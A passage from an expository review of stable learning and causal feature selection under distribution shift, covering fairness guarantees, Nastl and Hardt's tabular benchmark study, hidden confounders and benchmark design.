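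The key assumption guarantees calibration within groups, provided that the model has learned f(S) exactly and the data record the trait. Among people to whom the model assigns an 80 percent chance of the outcome, 80 percent will have it, in every group and environment. Calibration is a reasonable standard of fairness, but it can conflict with other standards. In the X-ray study, models with smaller gaps between groups in how often they missed illness tended to have larger gaps in calibration.

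The type of shift also determines which fairness guarantee still holds in a new environment. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) considers a hospital where a disease becomes more common in one group, while patients with the disease, and patients without it, look the same as before. Equalized odds still holds exactly, but calibration does not. The same test result now implies a higher risk in that group, which violates Cui and Athey's key assumption.

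An analyst therefore needs to know what kind of shift to expect. Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, propose statistical tests for this purpose. In two medical applications, they found shifts more complex than researchers often assume.

### When a protected trait is a cause

A more basic objection is that a protected trait may itself be causal. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, classify sex as a causal feature for a diabetes diagnosis, partly because pregnancy can reveal existing metabolic problems. A method that isolated each feature's effect would then give sex its own weight. This may be desirable in medicine. Yang and colleagues suggest that when a trait directly affects a disease, as sex affects breast cancer, a model's reliance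 on that trait should match its true effect.

In admissions or hiring, the same principle could preserve discrimination. If a university has favoured men in the past, sex is a genuine cause of the decisions in its records, and a stable one if other universities did the same. A model that recovered these causal relations perfectly would reproduce the bias.

Cui's group had addressed this problem before the Perspective appeared. In *Algorithmic Decision Making with Conditional Fairness*, Xu, Cui and colleagues (2020) discuss graduate admissions at Berkeley, where men had a higher admission rate overall, but that gap changed once researchers accounted for the departments people applied to. They propose that decision-makers name a set of "fair variables", F, such as choice of department. The prediction must be independent of the protected trait among people with the same values of F. This requirement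 is demographic parity when F is empty and equalized odds when F is the true outcome.

Xu and colleagues define conditional fairness without a causal model. They argue that causal definitions of fairness, which separate fair from unfair effects of a trait, need very strong assumptions and do not scale to large problems. They instead train a neural network with a penalty for unfairness. On data about income, occupations and reoffending, this gave a better balance of accuracy and conditional fairness than an adapted earlier method, especially when the fair variable had many possible values. They did not test whether the result would hold in a new environment.

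*A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) gives causality a larger role. An expert draws a diagram of how the variables affect one another and judges which pathways are fair. The fairest model is then the one that would predict best on data without the unfair pathways, even if no such data exist. This makes fairness a matter of distribution shift, the kind of problem stable learning addresses. But the expert still has to judge the pathways first, and reweighting the data to remove correlations cannot determine which ones are fair.

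## Do causal features predict better on new data?

In their joint papers, Cui and Athey assume that the relation between the stable features and the outcome is the same everywhere. This is a reasonable assumption for causes, because a process can keep working the same way when its inputs change. If a hospital starts admitting older patients, age may still affect each patient's survival as it did before.

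### The worst-case guarantee

Statisticians call such a change an intervention: something from outside alters a feature but leaves the process that produces the outcome alone. Suppose that a new environment differs from the training data only by interventions on the features, and that the data include every direct cause of the outcome. Then, as Nastl and Hardt set out, the coefficients of the true causal relation satisfy

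θ_causal = argmin_θ sup_Q E_Q[ ℓ(Y, f_θ(X)) ]

where f_θ(X) is the model's prediction, ℓ is the penalty for a wrong prediction, and Q ranges over every distribution that interventions on the features could produce, however large. In words, no other model has a smaller worst-case error. Bühlmann (2020), in *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*, treats causality itself as a problem of minimising risk, with a matching notion of robustness.

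For example, a model that predicts a disease partly from a symptom will go wrong when something other than the disease changes that symptom. If the change can be arbitrarily large, so can the error. A model that uses only the causes of the disease avoids this error.

### The cost of stability when shifts are mild

Most shifts are not the worst imaginable. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, give an example, loosely modelled on skin cancer, with two causes and two symptoms:

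Y = X₁ + X₂ + noise, X₃ = Y + noise, X₄ = Y + noise.

Every noise term has a variance of 1, and so do the two causes. In the new environment, an outside influence adds t to each of X₁, X₂ and X₃, while X₄ depends on the disease as before. The mean squared errors of models trained in the old environment are then:

| Shift t | Causes only | Causes and X₄ | All four features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
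| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.33 |

The model with all four features has an error of 1/3 + t²/9. It has the lowest error of the three models up to t = √(3/2), or about 1.22, and a lower error than the causes-only model up to about t = 2.45, which is nearly two and a half times the standard deviation of the noise.

The column for X₄ shows that a feature can be stable without being a cause. Pfister, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Stabilizing Variable Selection and Regression*, call the best set of stable features the "stable blanket". It contains the direct causes and may contain other features. They prove that a regression on it has the smallest mean squared error of any regression that carries over to new environments. Cui and Athey's definition would also count X₄ as stable. But the example breaks their key assumption that unstable features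 add nothing to the prediction once the stable ones are known, because X₃ still improves the prediction when the other three features are known.

*A Universal Hierarchy of Shift-Stable Distributions* (Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria, 2019) describes a trade-off between stability and average performance. In their simulated example, an unstable relation has a strength of 5 in the training data. The model that used this relation (the unstable model) predicted better than the stable model over a range of strengths around 5, and much worse further away. They then drew the new strength from a normal distribution centred on the training value. The unstable model had the lower average error as long as the standard deviation was below about 3.1, which is a large shift for a relation of strength 5, but its worst error was higher at every standard deviation they tried.

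They found the same trade-off in 17,379 hourly records of bicycle rentals, with each season as an environment. One model used four weather measurements, and the other used only humidity and wind speed, which a statistical procedure had picked out as stable. In seasons other than the one used for training, the model with all four had an average error of 51, against 58 for the stable model. But its errors spanned a range of 105, against 35. A rule that weights steadiness as heavily as the one in Cui and Athey's 2018 paper would probably choose the stable model, while a bicycle company might reasonably choose the other. (The stable pair leaves out temperature, which surely affects how many people cycle.)

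Cui and Athey's 2020 method had shown a similar pattern on air pollution, where it did worse than the baselines in states that resembled the training state.

### Nastl and Hardt's test on 16 tasks

The size of real shifts is an empirical question. Nastl and Hardt examined 16 prediction tasks on tabular data, covering health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Most of the tasks came from TableShift, a collection of data sets for studying distribution shift. Each task had separate training and testing environments.

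They consulted published research, government sources and a medical practitioner to classify the features. Their diabetes task, in which the environments are racial groups, has 25 features:

| Class | Rule | Features in the diabetes task |
|---|---|---|
| Causal (4) | Almost certainly affects the outcome, and the reverse is hard to argue | Sex, education, marital status, former smoking |
| Arguably causal (17, including the 4 above) | Also includes features whose effect is plausible but uncertain, and features that the outcome may affect in return | Obesity, diet, alcohol, exercise, current smoking, mental health and others |
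| Anti-causal (6) | The outcome almost certainly affects the feature, and the reverse is hard to argue | High blood pressure, high cholesterol, heart disease, health insurance and others |

For each set of features, they trained a wide range of models, including tree ensembles, neural networks and methods designed for distribution shift. They tuned the models only on data from the training environments. On the eight tasks with enough training environments, they also ran five causal methods. One was invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which is designed to learn a representation of the data for which the same predictor is best in every training environment. The main results come from about 42,000 trained models.

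In all 16 tasks, models with all the features had the highest accuracy in both the training and the new environments, allowing for statistical error. Models with the arguably causal features came next, and those with the causal features came last. In seven tasks, accuracy dropped significantly less from the training environments to the new ones with all the features than with the causal features. The reverse was true in only one task, predicting deaths in hospital, where the causal model's accuracy dropped less because it predicted the more common outcome for everyone.

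The most surprising result came from the five tasks that had anti-causal features. On their own, these features predicted no better than a constant guess in the training environments, and in two tasks they did extremely badly in the new environments. Yet adding them to the causal features improved accuracy in the new environments in all five tasks.

The causal methods never did better than standard models trained on the arguably causal features. Algorithms that try to discover causes from data mostly returned none. One did return causes of unemployment, but these included the number of weeks a person had worked in the past year, which is more plausibly a result of unemployment.

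Nastl and Hardt trained another 468,000 models to check whether mistakes in classifying the features could explain the findings. They removed causal features one at a time, added features to the arguably causal set, and tried 500 random subsets of features per task. Only one task, predicting whether a student answers a question correctly, gave a different result. Removing the skill being tested, such as rounding, raised accuracy in the new environment. But that skill is clearly a cause of whether the student answers correctly, so this exception doesn't favour causal features either.

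### How far the result counts against stable learning

Nastl and Hardt conclude that the theory's assumptions are unlikely to hold in data of this kind, so they don't regard their findings as contradicting it. The assumption that the features include every direct cause is especially doubtful for their strict causal sets. In the hospital mortality task, they classed 5 of 7,491 features as causal, and in seven of the 16 tasks the causal models essentially predicted the more common outcome.

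The arguably causal features make for a fairer comparison. In 15 tasks, their drop in accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of all the features. The study therefore gives no evidence that accuracy holds up better or worse with this broader set than with all the features.

The answer also depends on how performance is measured. Nastl and Hardt compared accuracy on the shifts in their data sets, whereas the theorem concerns the worst possible shift. They also did not report how much a model's error varied across new environments, which Cui and Athey's stability error measures. In the bicycle data, the model with all the features predicted best on average but did extremely badly in some seasons.

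The study did not include Cui and Athey's algorithms, so it bears on their premise but not directly on their methods. It counts against one version of the premise, because the remaining features improved accuracy in the training environments too. They would have added nothing there if the causal features satisfied the key assumption. Cui and Athey could reply that their "causal" features include stable signs of the outcome, such as a cat's ears, and that high blood pressure may be a stable sign of diabetes. That would reconcile the result with stability, but it would also mean that an analyst can't use the distinction between causes and effects to decide which features to trust.

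The key assumption also helps to explain the result. If environments differ only in how the features are distributed, the best prediction from all the features is the same in every environment. Nastl and Hardt similarly observe that if environments are reweighted versions of one another, the best classifier in one is the best in all. This is true when the weights depend only on the features, but it can fail when they also depend on the outcome. A flexible model with plenty of data can come close to this best prediction without special treatment of unstable features. Cui and Athey's two papers address cases where examples are scarce or the model has the wrong form, and a test designed for those cases might give a different result.

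### Hidden causes and their stand-ins

Some replies accept the result and attribute it to causes missing from the data. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) attributes it to hidden confounders. When the distribution of an unrecorded confounder differs between environments, the relation between the feature it affects and the outcome also changes, even if that feature causes the outcome.

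They illustrate this with simulated data in which the outcome rises with a feature inside every environment. A hidden confounder has a different average in each environment, and a regression on the pooled data shows the outcome falling as the feature rises. IRM and two similar methods gave much the same wrong result. The regression got the direction right when it also included summary statistics of the feature in each environment, and it improved further with an extra feature that carried information about the confounder. They argue that models need to learn relations specific to each environment as well as those that all environments share. Cui and Athey's method uses only one training environment, so it can't learn how relations differ between environments, and its theory assumes there are no hidden confounders.

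Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, explain why a feature that is not a cause can be so useful. In their example, the outcome has two causes, C₁ and C₂, but the data omit C₁:

Y = C₁ + C₂ + noise, X = C₁ − C₂ + noise.

X has no effect on Y, but it carries information about the missing cause. In the hospital example, income might play this part if the records left out the quality of patients' treatment. With every variance equal to 1, and a model trained where nothing has shifted, their equations give the following mean squared errors:

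| Change in the new environment | C₂ only | C₂ and X |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1.5 |
| Mean of C₁ moves by δ | 2 + δ² | 1.5 + δ²/4 |
| Noise of variance δ² added to X | 2 | 1.5 + δ²/4 |

When the hidden cause shifts, larger shifts make X more useful for prediction. When the disturbance affects X itself, the model predicts better without X once δ exceeds √2, or about 1.41. Whether a shift favours stable or unstable features therefore depends on which variable shifts as well as on the size of the shift.

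Zuo and Wang propose a method that decides which features to use in each new environment. It learns from many training environments how the distribution of the features relates to their usefulness, and it needs only the features, not the outcomes, from the new environment. On the bicycle data, with each day as an environment, its error was 33.8, compared with 35.1 for ordinary least squares. A method that searches for features with an unchanging relation to the outcome found none and had an error of 47.4. The best result, 30.4, came from a model that let every coefficient vary with the day's weather pattern, which fits Reddy and colleagues' argument. On census data from US states and Puerto Rico, the differences were tiny. No method that lacks outcomes from the new environment can always choose the right features, because extra noise in C₁ and extra noise in X change the observed features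 in the same way but require opposite decisions about X.

Recording every cause would still not be enough if the causes had different effects in different places. Nastl and Hardt point out that social scientists expect this. For example, smaller classes improved teaching outcomes in Tennessee, but much less in California. Such differences violate the assumption that a single function f holds in all environments, and we could not learn the effect in California by reweighting Tennessee's data. The 2021 theoretical analysis from Cui's group does not resolve this problem, because it concerns covariate shift, in which the distribution of the features changes but their relation to the outcome does not.

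### Whether the tests were hard enough

Another reply, which Zuo and Wang attribute to Salaudeen and colleagues (2025), is that many benchmarks favour standard training because their shifts leave intact the spurious correlations it exploits. A model that relies on these correlations therefore still benefits from them in the new environment.

Benchmarks built around a strong, simple misleading cue tend to give different results. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) argues that these benchmarks favour methods designed to remove the cue, while subtle shifts spread over many features make the task harder. One of its tests uses images of handwritten digits in which colour is the misleading cue. With 500 training images, IRM was slightly more accurate than standard training in the new environment, at 72 percent against 69 percent. With 2,000 images, the gap narrowed to 91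 percent against 90 percent.

It isn't clear that such benchmarks resemble the problems for which people use predictive models. Even research that favours causal features has found non-causal ones useful. *Causally-informed Deep Learning towards Explainable and Generalizable Outcomes Prediction in Critical Care* (2025) proposes a model for intensive care that uses only direct causes, on the grounds that this is optimal in the worst case, but a version with all the variables performed better still. Nastl and Hardt think advocates of causal methods now bear the burden of proof and should produce real data sets on which these methods succeed.

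One of the two medical candidates they suggest is predicting deaths from pneumonia. Subbaswamy and colleagues describe a model, trained on hospital patients, that associated asthma with a lower risk of death because the hospital sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care. Using the model to decide whom to admit would have been dangerous, because it rated these patients as low-risk. Stable learning is meant to prevent this kind of failure, but selecting causes would not obviously have prevented it, since asthma may well affect a patient's chance of survival. Subbaswamy and colleagues' remedy requires a record of who received intensive care. Without that record, the data lack a stable feature, and Cui and Athey's assumptions fail.

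A few examples with known outcomes from the new environment can settle some of these choices. Kostin and colleagues study an analyst who has such examples and several candidate models, some using all the features and some using only the stable ones. To choose reliably between two models whose errors differ by Δ, the analyst needs a number of examples proportional to 1/Δ, and at least a minimum that grows with the number of features. A large shift makes the models' errors differ more, so the analyst needs fewer examples. When there are too few examples to tell the models apart, they prove that no algorithm can reliably get the full benefit of the better one.
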